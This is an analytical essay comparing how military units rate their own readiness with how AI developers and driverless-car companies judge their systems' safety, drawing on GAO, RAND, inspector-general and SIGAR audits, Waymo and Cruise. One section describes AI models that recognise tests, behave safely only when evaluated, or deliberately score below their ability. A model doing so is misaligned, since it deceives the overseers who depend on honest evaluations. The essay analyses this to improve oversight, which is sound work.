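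The Pentagon rejected GAO's recommendations, but the services later made the changes, according to GAO's follow-up. The Army now marks resetting units in a separate field and has them report their actual readiness. Both services added rules to their software, including one that blocks a report if the unit identifies a deficiency without describing it. The follow-up gives no new error rates, so it is unclear how much the reports improved.

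### What accurate records leave out

A unit can report every figure correctly and still give a false impression of what it can do. Its percentages for people and equipment compare what it has with an official list of what it should have, and that list may suit a different mission from the one the unit is preparing for.

*Readiness Reporting for an Adaptive Army* (2013), a study by the American research organization RAND, concluded that the Army's reporting system worked but did not show how far units had drifted from their original purpose during a decade of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army sponsored the study, which followed only one battalion closely.

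That infantry battalion received several missions in succession. It first trained for conventional warfare and eventually had to support Special Forces in Afghan villages. The commander broke up the companies and platoons into self-sufficient squads, and some soldiers had to retrain for different jobs. The reporting software could compare the battalion only with an official structure that it no longer had. If the new squads were short of specialists, the commander could report this only in written comments. The brigade knew about the situation from other reports, but the battalion's officers worried that the details would be lost as the data moved further up.

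RAND's researchers also read about two years of the Army's strategic readiness updates. Units available to deploy almost always rated themselves T-1, or fully trained for their standard tasks. Some of them also reported concentrating on a specialized set of tasks. The researchers doubted that units with so little time and equipment could have mastered both sets. One unit admitted that the more it trained for its assigned mission, the less able it was to do the one it was designed for.

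Drift could also make ratings too low. The Army rushed new equipment to units in both wars, much of it to protect soldiers from bombs and ambushes. Most of the new equipment was not on the units' official lists, so it did not count toward their standard ratings.

The list of requirements can also be wrong. Hull describes a new capability whose readiness scores fell for five years while the capability was improving. The early scores had been too high because the service did not yet understand what the units needed. Accurate personnel and maintenance records would not have exposed this, since the mistake was in the requirement.

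Headquarters can also raise ratings by changing how it counts. In October 2011, the Army set its software to automatically count substitutes that a unit already owned against its equipment shortages, because Army leaders thought the ratings were too low. A unit with 85 of 100 required items and six acceptable substitutes would go from 85 to 91 percent, and from S-2 to S-1, without receiving any new equipment. RAND's researchers thought the Army was using substitutes and exemptions modestly and appropriately. If the substitutes do the job, the new figure is more accurate, but a reader comparing September with October needs to know that the rule changed.

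### Test logs as a developer's records

Applied to AI, Hull's view would be that developers can judge their own models if they tie their judgments to good records. The people who built a model know it better than any outsider does. They can test versions from before the safety training, and they know which prompts their colleagues have already tried. They can spend a month on a strange result, while a visiting tester may have only a week.

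Inside knowledge does not always produce good judgment, though. Hull notes that commanders who create a toxic atmosphere in their units are unlikely to realize it and, in his experience, tend to be the ones who call their units ready for anything. The engineers who designed a model's safeguards may likewise be slower than others to see how someone could get around them.

Automatic test logs could provide some of the same checks on self-reported ratings as the Army's personnel and maintenance databases. The software that runs a test can save the model version, every prompt, every answer, the score and the time. Suppose staff give a model the same virology test with five methods of prompting, and it scores 48, 51, 53, 55 and 70 percent. If the safety case mentions only the 55, anyone with the log can ask about the 70. Staff would then have to explain the omission, and they may have a good reason,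 such as a prompt that accidentally contained some of the answers.

A developer could also copy the Army's practice of keeping the calculated grade next to the commander's opinion. Before a test, staff would write down the score that would count as crossing the capability threshold. Afterwards, they would record the actual score and their decision. A reader could then count how often the developer had overruled its own test results, much as GAO counted the C-4 units that answered "yes".

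These logs would still be weaker evidence than the Army's records, because the Army keeps most of its records for purposes other than rating readiness. A soldier who is missing from the personnel system will complain about not being paid, and a mechanic who doesn't log a broken truck won't get the part to fix it. If a test run is missing from a developer's log, nobody outside the testing team is likely to notice. Bills for computing time may be the closest equivalent to the Army's records. If they show 40 test runs and the log contains 12, the developer would have to explain the difference.

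Control of the logs matters for the same reason. A battalion can change the figures in its report, but headquarters can still check the original records. An AI developer owns both the log and the safety case, so if the managers who want the release can delete log entries, comparing the two proves very little. A separate team or an outside reviewer could hold a copy of the log that those managers cannot alter.

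Even an unaltered log covers only the tests that somebody chose to run. A developer might have perfect records of its biology and hacking tests but none on a danger that its staff had not considered. Staff could also avoid an awkward result by not running the test that might produce it. Developers have a weaker case than fighter squadrons for skipping tests because of cost. About 6,000 Army units report their readiness, while a developer has far fewer models to clear, although the slowest tests can still take longer than it is willing to wait.

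The Army counts an unmeasured area as a 4 in combined reports. A developer could likewise publish a list of required tests before it trains a model and count any missing result as a failure. Staff would then gain nothing by skipping a listed test, but this remedy is only partial because they could still leave a test off the list.

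## The case that military units and AI models are too different to compare

A battalion is several hundred people whose skills fade and whose trucks wear out, while a language model is a file of numbers that a company can copy exactly. It is reasonable to doubt that we can learn anything about rating models from how battalions are rated. Some of the differences make a developer's judgments easier to trust than a commander's, and others make them harder to trust.

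### Claims that something will not happen

A commander who reports C-1 claims that the unit can do something, while a developer's safety case often claims that something will not happen. One good exercise is strong evidence for the commander's claim. No single test supports the developer's claim as strongly, because some untried prompt might still cause the outcome the developer has ruled out.

Suppose hired attackers try 300 ways of getting past a model's safeguards, and all fail. Even if those attempts were a fair sample of what real attackers would try, the true success rate could be as high as 1 percent, because a 1 percent rate would still produce 300 failures in a row about one time in 20. At that rate, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers may also do better than the sample, since they can tell one another what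 works.

Lack of effort in a test also makes a battalion look less ready than it is, whereas it makes a model look safer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to cover weak testing and later gains in ability, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave such margins out. If anything, then, the military's experience understates how easily a developer could be too optimistic.

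### Ratings that go out of date

Military units lose readiness as trained people leave and equipment breaks, but a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, stay the same until someone changes them. An outside reviewer could therefore rerun last June's test on the same model, which isn't possible with a battalion whose people and equipment have since changed. This is an advantage for developers, provided that they keep the old version and let the reviewer use it.

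But a model can become more dangerous even if its weights don't change. A model that couldn't break into a network in March may be able to in September, after someone connects it to better software tools. A safeguard that worked at launch may fail once somebody posts a way around it. A developer that tests a model only before release has no equivalent of the Army's monthly reports, so its safety case can go out of date.

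### Evidence after release

A military unit may wait years for a war that tests its rating, while a popular model gets a hard test on its first day. If the model readily does something its developer said it would refuse to do, users will soon find out. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10 million conversations. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching it, but a billion conversations after release would include about 100 cases. Commanders get far less feedback than this, so the military comparison is weak for faults that appear in ordinary use.

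The comparison is stronger for the harms that frontier safety frameworks mainly address. A person who gets useful help with a pathogen won't report it, and the conversation may look like ordinary biology. For loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no relevant historical data. On these risks, a released model resembles a battalion in peacetime, because one would expect a quiet year whether the rating was right or wrong.

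The public can't find faults in a model it can't use. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that outsiders know far less about how companies approve this internal use than about how they approve public releases.

### Careers and revenue

An officer who overrates a unit is protecting a reputation, and may have moved to another post before anyone finds out. An AI developer can't leave its model behind so easily, because it may face lawsuits and lose customers if the model causes a disaster. That gives the developer a reason for caution that a departing commander lacks.

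However, a company can't lose more than it is worth, and a pandemic would cost other people far more than that. By contrast, a company that delays a release loses revenue immediately and may lose its lead over competitors. The developer's incentives differ from the officer's, but they don't make its judgment more reliable.

### Tests that a model may recognize

Soldiers know when inspectors are watching and probably try harder, but this does little harm to a gunnery test because a crew can't hit targets it lacks the skill to hit. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, and researchers have run experiments on models that seek to please their grader. Such a model might refuse dangerous requests during testing and comply with them in ordinary use. It might also score below its real ability.

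This difference is the most worrying because it weakens the remedy Hull's view suggests, which is to tie judgments to good records. Even if a log accurately recorded every prompt and answer, and the developer's staff were completely honest, the results might still be a poor guide to what the model does outside the test. The Army's maintenance records don't have this problem, since a truck doesn't start more easily during an audit.

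### Whether safety cases suit AI at all

Ziosi and colleagues call it an open question whether safety cases are the right approach for a technology that changes as fast as frontier AI. Engineers designed safety cases for mature systems, and they are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Even a mature system can fail despite having a safety case, as when Britain's Royal Air Force lost one of its long-serving Nimrod aircraft to a fire in 2006. Safety cases also can't rule out risks that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues therefore warn that relying on them may create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable, severe failures.

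The objection about unknown risks applies to every method. A developer that writes no safety case still has to decide whether to release the model, and its reasoning is harder to criticize. The objection about speed is more specific to AI. If staff spend three months arguing that a model is safe and the company replaces it a month after release, they may have to redo most of that work. Driverless-car companies already have this problem, because they keep updating their software and must decide each time whether it is ready for the road.

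### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, resembles an AI developer more than a battalion does. It builds software, judges whether each version is safe enough, and sells the result to the public. Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week in an early 2026 filing with a California regulator.

In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe how the company they work for approves a release of its driving software. Before each round of evaluation, the person in charge of each test method recommends targets, which a steering committee of senior leaders reviews and a Safety Board approves. Staff then assess the new version against 12 criteria. For one, they predict its collisions per million miles and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers. For another, they test how it responds when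 another road user creates a danger, and compare its response with a benchmark such as a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver. Some criteria cover whether staff have finished their safety work rather than how the car drives.

The person in charge of each method reports the results, the committee drafts a recommendation, and the board decides. The board can also approve limited service by starting with part of the fleet, capping the total mileage, or allowing fewer miles in a city where the software's performance is less certain. Staff then check whether the cars perform as predicted, and the company can suspend the service if they don't.

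Under the Army's rules, one bad area lowers a unit's overall rating. Waymo's leaders instead weigh the results on all 12 criteria together, and no criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* leaves out the numerical targets, so readers can't tell whether a version passed easily or barely.

Waymo has a partial answer to the objection about speed. In its safety case, the company mainly defends its evaluation methods, which staff apply to each new version, so they do not have to make a new argument for every update. The team that wrote the safety case was independent of the people who developed or ran the methods, and another internal reviewer checked the document for bias.

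An AI developer could copy this arrangement, but it would probably work less well. A new version of Waymo's software still only drives a car, while a new language model may have abilities that nobody has written a test for. The developer would therefore have to revise its method more often than Waymo does.

### Who checks Waymo

TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, audited Waymo's safety case program and the program through which remote staff advise the cars. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors reviewed policies, interviewed employees and spent several days watching the remote operation. They confirmed that both programs followed industry guidance. The audit is useful evidence about Waymo's procedures, but it does not show how safely the cars drive.

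Waymo also needs the state's permission, unlike the imaginary AI developer in the first section. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must be satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk before it issues a permit. Waymo must apply again before expanding into new areas. The rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also require a structured safety case and, for ordinary cars, 50,000 miles of testing at each stage.

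Even so, serious faults reached the road. In late 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses with flashing red lights. It said that every affected car had the fix by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after that, and that the federal regulator is now investigating whether the fix was adequate. Even if Waymo had installed the update in every affected car, the update may not have worked.

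Waymo's freeway service had similar trouble. Its cars had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered public rides there in November 2025, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) recounts what followed. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 and in June reported that its cars had entered closed work zones more than a dozen times. It later resumed service, but on November 5 three of its cars drove into another closure, and six days later the DMV barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways. By the end of the month, Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped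 for police hand signals.

None of this proves that Waymo's reviews were inflated. The company claims its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and they could be much safer than people overall while handling roadworks badly. Without the targets, outsiders can't tell whether the Safety Board expected and accepted such incidents or was surprised by them.

Outsiders could see Waymo's incidents. The Austin school district documented 19 school-bus violations, and a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass police who were slowing traffic. The DMV could then close the freeways to Waymo and leave it running on ordinary streets. Bystanders would find it much harder to notice a model helping someone design a pathogen.

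### What Cruise left unsaid

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company majority-owned by General Motors, lost its permission to run driverless cars in California because of how it reported an accident. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise briefed regulators the next day.

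Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate those briefings, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator. The investigators interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. They found that more than 100 employees, including some who briefed officials, had been told about the dragging before the meetings. Cruise planned to play a full video of the accident and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first collision.

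The investigators blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, among other failings. They did not find that anyone meant to mislead. That conclusion calls for some caution, because the companies under scrutiny commissioned the report and the investigators did not interview the regulators. The investigators examined how Cruise passed on bad news but not whether its cars were safe, so their findings do not address whether Cruise released the cars too early.

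In Admiral Richardson's story, layers of superiors softened bad news before it reached the top. Cruise's leaders knew the bad news by the next morning but did not state it plainly to regulators. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere and its chief executive resigned.

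### The parts of the military comparison that survive

Although a battalion and an AI model differ physically, in both cases people with an interest in a favorable result help produce the evidence and then judge it. Cruise's briefings suggest that a technology company can give outsiders the wrong impression without planning to deceive them, much as some Army units do.

The comparison is most useful for rare and severe harms, because ordinary use of a model, like peacetime for a military unit, does not reliably expose a mistaken rating. It is much less useful for a model's everyday behavior, which users test constantly.

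If commanders overrated their battalions by one C-level on average, nobody could convert that error into a number of jailbreaks or an added chance of a pandemic. But it would still matter whether the errors were mostly small or large, and whether they were mostly in the same direction. The military can investigate this better than AI developers can, because it sometimes has units fight a trained opponent after rating themselves, while outside observers watch.

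## Reported readiness compared with tested performance

Measuring rating inflation requires comparing the rating with something the unit doesn't control. A mock battle works best because a battalion can't improve the result by filling in a form differently. Auditors have more often compared ratings with other records or with what officers say in private. These comparisons are cheaper and can still expose errors, but they don't show how well a unit fights.

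### Seven battalions against a trained enemy

The US Army stages mock battles at its combat training centers. In 1990, the National Training Center in California had 2,800 people playing a Soviet motorized rifle regiment, and an exercise lasted 11 to 14 days. Laser equipment on troops and vehicles registered hits, and observers taped the radio traffic.

For GAO's *Army Training* (1991), auditors followed seven battalions through exercises at two of these centers. Six were from the active Army and one was from the National Guard, a part-time force. The auditors chose them by judgment, not at random. They compared each commander's latest assessment of the battalion's essential tasks with the center observers' evaluation. They also checked the battalion's training rating, which the Army still based on the commander's estimate of the training days needed. An estimate of up to 14 days earned the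 top rating, and one of more than 42 days earned the lowest.

All seven battalions did worse at the center than their reports indicated. Five had the top training rating, which amounted to a forecast that they would be fully trained within two weeks. The exercise lasted about two weeks, so it was a rough check on that forecast. At the end, they still had not mastered many of their essential tasks.

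One mechanized infantry battalion had rated itself trained in reacting to a chemical attack, but in a simulated attack, 114 of the 125 soldiers observed reacted incorrectly. It had also rated itself trained in using artillery and mortars. In a live-fire mission, six of its mortar rounds landed 1,800 meters short of the target.

The commander of a field artillery battalion had rated the battalion "trained" in fire support, which means shelling the enemy on behalf of other units, but it could not do this effectively at any point in the exercise. The commander had marked four of the seven fire support subtasks on the paperwork as needing practice before rating the task as a whole "trained".

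A light infantry battalion had rated itself trained in air assault, in which helicopters carry troops into an attack. At the training center, its assault force landed in the wrong place and took simulated casualties from friendly fire. The battalion had admitted that it needed practice in several other tasks, including defense, but still had the top training rating.

In both battalions, some of the optimism arose when the commander combined several judgments into one grade. A reader with the full list would have seen weaknesses that the summary grade hid. The same could happen in a safety case if a developer's staff recorded doubts about several of the smaller claims but none about the main claim.

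### Why the battalions looked better at home

The battalions had done most of their training at their home bases, where conditions were much easier. At one base, an infantry battalion practiced against a platoon of engineers. Another infantry unit marked a chemically contaminated area with warning cards on the ground and on trees, but it held the exercise at night, when the soldiers couldn't read the cards. Some exercises stopped for the weekend. None that the auditors watched tested whether a unit could keep going after losing its leaders.

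A commander who had seen only this training could sincerely believe the battalion was ready. A developer's staff could make the same mistake if they tried only a few obvious tricks against a safeguard and concluded it was strong.

Higher headquarters also evaluated four of the seven battalions at home before they went to a center, but in three of those evaluations, the evaluators skipped most of the essential tasks for chemical, biological and nuclear warfare. Officers at several units told GAO that evaluators often discussed serious weaknesses informally and left them out of the formal report because they did not want to damage a commander's career. Anyone who relied on the report would therefore miss problems that the commander knew about. GAO heard this in interviews and did not count how often it happened.

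Outside evaluators could be more generous than the unit itself. During a National Guard engineer company's annual training, the evaluator rated it as needing practice in chemical, biological and nuclear defense, a better rating than the "untrained" its own commander had given it shortly before. Its soldiers did not know how to put on their masks or suits, and some had not brought suits.

### The dispute over using center results

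GAO recommended that the Army stop relying mainly on training at home for its ratings and use the independent assessments from the centers. The Pentagon accepted most of GAO's findings but rejected this proposal. A battalion went to a center only about once in a commander's two-year tour, so its results would go out of date, and many support units never went. The Pentagon argued that readiness depended on more than a short exercise.

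GAO then clarified that the center's assessment would be a baseline, which the commander would update every month. If a battalion did badly at fire support in March, its April report would start from that result, and the commander could raise the rating only by pointing to later training that had fixed the problem. The commander would also have to account for the loss of key people. GAO accepted that this would not work for units that never visited a center.

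The Pentagon was right that results go out of date. The Army put off routine transfers until after a center visit, and one artillery battalion then lost nearly 60 percent of its key leaders. Four of the battalions did little or no unit training for at least three months after they got home.

The existing ratings did not reflect these changes either. Only two of the seven battalions reported a lower training rating after their visit to the center than before it. The reasons GAO records for reduced ratings are staff turnover, a switch to a new tank and a shortage of radios, not poor performance at the center. The hardest test available in peacetime seems to have had no effect on the ratings the battalions reported.

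GAO's compromise would also suit AI models, which developers may update faster than outsiders can test them. An outside reviewer's test of one version could be the baseline. For each later version, the developer would either explain what had changed and why the earlier result still held, or run the test again.

### Whether the test was too hard

Officials at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command thought the centers were too challenging. They believed the opposing force was better than any enemy the units were likely to meet and the exercise was more stressful than real combat. Other officials thought the centers came closer to the conditions Army doctrine called for.

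If the first group was right, a battalion could lose at the center and still be ready for war. That would explain some of the defeats, but it poorly explains why helicopters landed in the wrong place or soldiers did not respond properly to a chemical attack, because those are failures at basic parts of the job.

The battalions also arrived better prepared than usual because their bases gave them priority for training beforehand, while other units did support work. The commander of another battalion waiting its turn said that his unit had gone eight months without field maneuvers at platoon level or above. An ordinary battalion sent to the center without warning would probably have done worse than these seven.

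### How many days the Guard brigades needed

During the Gulf War, the Army mobilized three National Guard brigades whose wartime role was to complete active divisions. According to GAO's *National Guard*, officials involved in their training believed the brigades' readiness reports were far from accurate. The officials remained skeptical after the brigades revised their ratings, so the commands responsible for the training tested the brigades' skills themselves.

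GAO's *Army National Guard* indicates how large such errors could be. Guard brigades estimated that they would need 42 days of training or less after a call-up, but Gulf War experience and a 1996 RAND study suggested 70 to 80 days. By those figures, the brigades would have needed at least two-thirds more time than they estimated, and a general who relied on their estimate would have expected them about a month too early.

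Some brigade officials said they felt pressure to report needing 42 days of training or less to avoid a low rating. On the scale that GAO described in 1991, a unit needing 43 days got the lowest training rating. Hull describes a similar pattern of units sitting just above a grade boundary, but those units had real equipment to count, while the brigades had only a forecast.

This is the clearest public measure of how large the errors were, but it applies to part-time brigades with little time to train together. Active battalions may have made much smaller errors. The figure of 70 to 80 days is also partly an estimate.

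### Counting Marine aircraft

Auditors can check a count of working aircraft more easily than an opinion about training. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *United States Marine Corps Aviation Squadron Aircraft Readiness Reporting* (2018) covers reports from December 2017 through February 2018 by ten squadrons that flew either F/A-18 fighters or CH-53E heavy helicopters. The auditors did not choose the squadrons at random.

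Each report gave the number of mission-capable aircraft (those able to fly at least one of their missions) in both the equipment section and the commander's assessment of the squadron's essential tasks. Officials at the next level of command said the number in the assessment should not exceed the number in the equipment section, but in five of the ten squadrons it did, by one to three aircraft.

One helicopter squadron overstated its count in all three months, and the other four did so once each. If every squadron filed one report a month, 7 of the 30 reports contained an overstatement. The excess totaled 13 aircraft, an average of less than half an aircraft per report across all 30.

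An error of three aircraft can still matter a great deal to one squadron. In Hull's example of a squadron with ten aircraft, reporting seven working aircraft instead of four would raise the grade from R-4 to R-2. But the Marine squadrons' extra aircraft appeared in the assessment of tasks, so they were more likely to affect the commander's answer about the mission than the equipment grade.

The audit can't show that errors usually ran upward. The auditors compared two parts of the same report and did not inspect the aircraft, so both numbers could have been wrong. They also looked for cases where the second number was too high, and a number that was too low would not have broken the rule.

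Another of their checks could detect both overstated and understated readiness. Four commanders misreported whether they had the equipment for their tasks. Three reported having enough when they didn't, while the fourth reported a shortage despite having enough aircraft, because the squadron expected to be short later. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern.

The DoD Inspector General blamed unclear rules and weak supervision, not dishonesty. Marine Corps rules required commanders to report their squadron's "present state" but did not clearly define it. Four squadrons used an average for the previous month, and one used a seven-day forecast. Officials at the next level admitted giving the reports only a cursory review and trusting the commanders to be accurate. The Marine Corps promised clearer rules and better training. It also planned to send the next headquarters an automatic email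 whenever a report arrived, but the inspector general replied that this did not appear to ensure accurate data.

The same office had found worse record-keeping in a 2013 audit of six MV-22 Osprey squadrons. According to Marine Corps Times' *Osprey readiness a challenge years after troubling report* (2015), maintenance staff had recorded an aircraft's status improperly in 167 of 200 cases, and 199 of 265 readiness reports gave the condition of equipment inaccurately. One squadron reported an Osprey as fully mission capable for two weeks while its battery was dead.

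These error rates are very high, but they do not measure inflation, because the published figures do not separate errors that made a squadron look better from other errors. The high error rates do weaken Hull's argument that headquarters can check a unit's report against source records, because the records were often wrong. In 2015, a Marine Corps spokesman said the service had no process for measuring the accuracy of its internal reporting.

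### Ratings and private worries

In March 1997, GAO told a House subcommittee that official readiness ratings sometimes looked better than what its staff had heard on visits to units. Officers had complained about frequent deployments, personnel shortages and the diversion of money from training and maintenance, but the overall ratings of the units that deployed most often had stayed fairly stable.

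Army commanders generally thought that a unit would need three to six months after peacekeeping to recover its combat skills, but GAO saw little sign of this in the ratings. A study by the Army's center for lessons learned suggested having returning units report C-5 for four months. In another case, the rules allowed a division that was due to deploy early in a war to report C-1 overall while rating its chemical and biological equipment C-4.

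Military leaders gave GAO two explanations for the ratings: some commanders saw them as scorecards that could affect their promotion, and others had a "can do" optimism that made them reluctant to report a decline. But GAO's witness could not say conclusively that the peacekeeping units should have reported lower ratings. Many of the officers' worries were about what would happen if the strain continued, whereas a rating describes the unit's current condition. Officers who want more money from Congress also have a reason to emphasize problems to congressional auditors.

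Eisman (1997), in *Pentagon's System of Measuring Readiness Has Some Shortcomings*, reported that generals, admirals and an undersecretary told a House subcommittee the same day that the forces were as well trained as ever, but that the Pentagon's way of measuring readiness was seriously flawed.

### When a commander's two ratings disagree

GAO later compared the two ratings that commanders provide, the C-levels and the "yes", "qualified yes" or "no" mission answers, for selected forces in fiscal years 2017 through 2019. It sorted the forces into 19 mission areas, such as fighters and attack submarines, and calculated average ratings for each year.

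GAO found that C-levels improved in 10 of the 19 areas, but mission answers improved in only five. So in at least five areas, units reported better resources but did not report being better able to do their missions. Both ratings rose for ground forces and fell for naval forces. For air, space and cyber forces, C-levels rose while mission answers got worse. When GAO extended the comparison to 2021, ratings were still up for ground forces and down for naval forces.

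The commander is responsible for both ratings, so neither can be used to test the other. The public version of the study leaves out the classified ratings, so readers can't tell whether the changes were large or trivial. GAO did not choose the forces at random, and only three of the 19 areas covered ground forces.

The result still fits poorly with the expectation that inflation is worst where commanders have the most discretion. Mission answers depend more on opinion than C-levels do, so commanders could easily have reported good news in them, but many did not, and the answers were less favorable than the C-levels. Commanders may have received people and spare parts before their units had learned to work with them. They may also have been judging their units against harder missions, since the 2018 defense strategy put more weight on fighting China or Russia.

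### Bad news in the services' own figures

The services still report poor results for much of their equipment. In March 2026, GAO told a Senate subcommittee that 25 of the 27 types of Army and Air Force aircraft it had reviewed missed their mission-capable goals for fiscal year 2024, 19 of them by more than 10 percentage points. None of the 11 types of Army ground vehicle that GAO reviewed reached the goal of 90 percent. Any inflation in these figures was too small to bring them up to the services' goals.

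Fleet figures like these can limit how many high ratings are believable, though they don't show whether individual commanders overrate their units. If a type of vehicle is working 80 percent of the time across the Army, the units that use it can't all be above 90 percent, provided both figures cover the same vehicles.

The testimony also reports GAO's preliminary finding that the Air Force's on-time figures can hide the full extent of delays in major aircraft overhauls. The Air Force sets a target date for each overhaul before the work begins, and may revise it when mechanics find unexpected corrosion or cracks. It mostly uses the revised date to judge whether the work finished on time. If it moves a June target to October and finishes in October, the overhaul counts as on time, although the squadron has waited four extra months.

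GAO also found that the Navy's data on its ships' crews was unreliable, so the Navy lacked an accurate picture of its gaps in skill and experience. The Navy did not track how many of the sailors assigned to a ship were available for duty. By February 2026, it had not acted on the 11 recommendations GAO had made about crew data almost two years earlier.

### What size of bias the evidence supports

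No public study gives the average number of C-levels by which American units overrate themselves. GAO did not convert the centers' evaluations into ratings it could compare with the reported ones, so the five top-rated battalions may have deserved anything from the second-best training rating to the worst.

Seven failures out of seven are also weaker evidence of inflated ratings than they seem. If each battalion were equally likely to do better or worse than reported, as Hull's view that the biases nearly cancel would suggest, all seven would do worse only about one time in 128. But five already had the top rating and could not have exceeded it. Even random, honest mistakes look like inflation among top-rated units, because strict commanders gave their units lower ratings, which leaves those units out of the group.

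The sample is also small. If only 65 percent of all battalions were overrated and GAO had chosen seven at random, all seven would have been overrated about one time in 20. The auditors had reasons to expect problems, too. A congressional subcommittee had asked GAO to examine how reliable the Army's evaluations were, and the inspector general returned to Marine aviation after finding bad records there. Units that nobody suspected may report more accurately.

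The 1991 study is also dated, because its battalions still used estimates of training days. The later task-based method may have reduced the bias, but the unit ratings needed to check this are classified.

The evidence supports the claim that battalions with high training ratings often performed well below those ratings against a serious opponent. Officials throughout the Army told GAO that units were widely known to do better at home than at the training centers. The Guard brigades' estimates were off by weeks of training, while the Marine squadrons' known errors were a few aircraft. These results fit a pattern in which bias is large in judgments about training and smaller in things people can count, but they can't establish it because they come from different services and decades.

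The Army could produce a much better estimate. In 1990, the two centers in the United States ran 23 exercises a year, so a decade at that rate would give more than 200 chances to compare a unit's rating with its performance. Analysts would need the centers' observers to grade units on the same tasks and scale that commanders use, which the evaluations in GAO's study did not do. They would also need to include units with middling ratings, because those units have room to perform better than they reported. AI developers could collect similar evidence by recording their verdict on each model before an outside reviewer tests it.

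## What a rating counts: the ratings of Afghan forces, 2005 to 2021

Most American unit ratings are secret, so outsiders can rarely see how a unit's form led to its grade. They can for some units of the Afghan army and police, which the United States and its allies rated while building them up to fight the Taliban. The fullest account is *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an office Congress created in 2008 to oversee American spending on rebuilding the country. SIGAR's auditors visited 18 army and police units and read 200 completed rating forms for police units. Theirs was the first independent evaluation of the rating system, which was already five years old, and they found that the form could make a unit look better than the rater believed it was.

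### Foreign mentors as raters

From July 2005 to April 2010, Afghan units received a Capability Milestone rating from CM1, the highest, to CM4. According to SIGAR's *Reconstructing the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2017), a CM1 unit could do its main mission, perhaps with some specified foreign help. A CM2 unit needed such help routinely, a CM3 unit could do only part of its mission, and a CM4 unit needed a great deal of help to do even that. Officials publicly described CM1 units as capable of "independent operations". At the end of March 2010, 34 of 150 army units and 15 of 130 police units were rated CM1.

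Foreign troops, not Afghan commanders, gave these ratings. They served either as mentors, who advised a unit, or as partners, who also planned and fought alongside it. Each month they rated army battalions and police districts and sent the results through regional commands to a coalition headquarters. Staff there condensed the reports into a briefing, and the Department of Defense passed summaries to the President and Congress.

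The coalition mentors who rated Afghan units, in place of the units' own commanders, were also responsible for improving them, and their governments wanted to hand the war over to the Afghans. A rising grade made the mentors look effective and the handover plan look successful. The coalition was therefore judging its own program, much as a developer does when its employees test a model that their colleagues trained.

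Others also noticed the pattern that the colonel described to Wong and Gerras, in which ratings of foreign units fell when a new American commander arrived. SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014), a study of the next rating system, reports that officials said new advisor teams tended to rate Afghan units lower than the previous team had. The officials attributed this to the new teams' lack of access to what their predecessors had observed. They may be right, but a unit's rating could still change because its rater had changed.

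Some regional commanders responded by reviewing the reports and blocking any drop in rating that the new team had not justified. Headquarters also checked the reasons for every change of rating, up or down, but lacked the staff to review ratings that stayed the same. Advisors therefore had less to explain when they repeated last quarter's rating than when they lowered it, which would have helped to keep ratings that were too high in place.

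### A full battalion with 469 soldiers

The 2010 audit describes a battalion of the Afghan army's 205th Corps that had 796 posts and 795 soldiers assigned to fill them. SIGAR gives this as 99 percent, which earned the battalion a CM1 for personnel. Only 469 of the assigned soldiers, or 59 percent, were present for duty. That percentage would have earned a CM3.

Nobody had to lie to produce the better grade, because the formula counted the soldiers on the books. The American method subtracts absent soldiers and would have rated the Afghan battalion P-4, with only 59 percent of its posts filled.

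This battalion was worse off than most. Across the army's combat units, 74 percent of assigned soldiers were present in March 2010. The others were away with permission or had left without it, and until that month an amnesty let those who had left return to the rolls without punishment. But 99 of the 150 army units were rated CM1 for personnel, so counting only the soldiers present would probably have lowered many grades.

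The police form's count of "available" officers included those whose superiors had sent them to work somewhere else. Mentors also told the auditors that they could not verify the figures, because the police manned scattered posts that were often too dangerous to visit. The problem continued after the rating system ended. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) gives a best estimate of about $300 million a year spent on pay for police whose existence nobody could verify.

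### Vehicles without drivers

Mentors rated the police with a structured checklist. Seventy percent of its measures were quantities of people, training and equipment. The rest of the rating came from the combined answers to 156 questions, which a mentor could mark "yes", "no" or "not observed". The threshold for CM1 was 85 percent. If all the measures counted equally, a district with full marks for quantities could have exceeded that threshold with slightly more than half marks on the questions.

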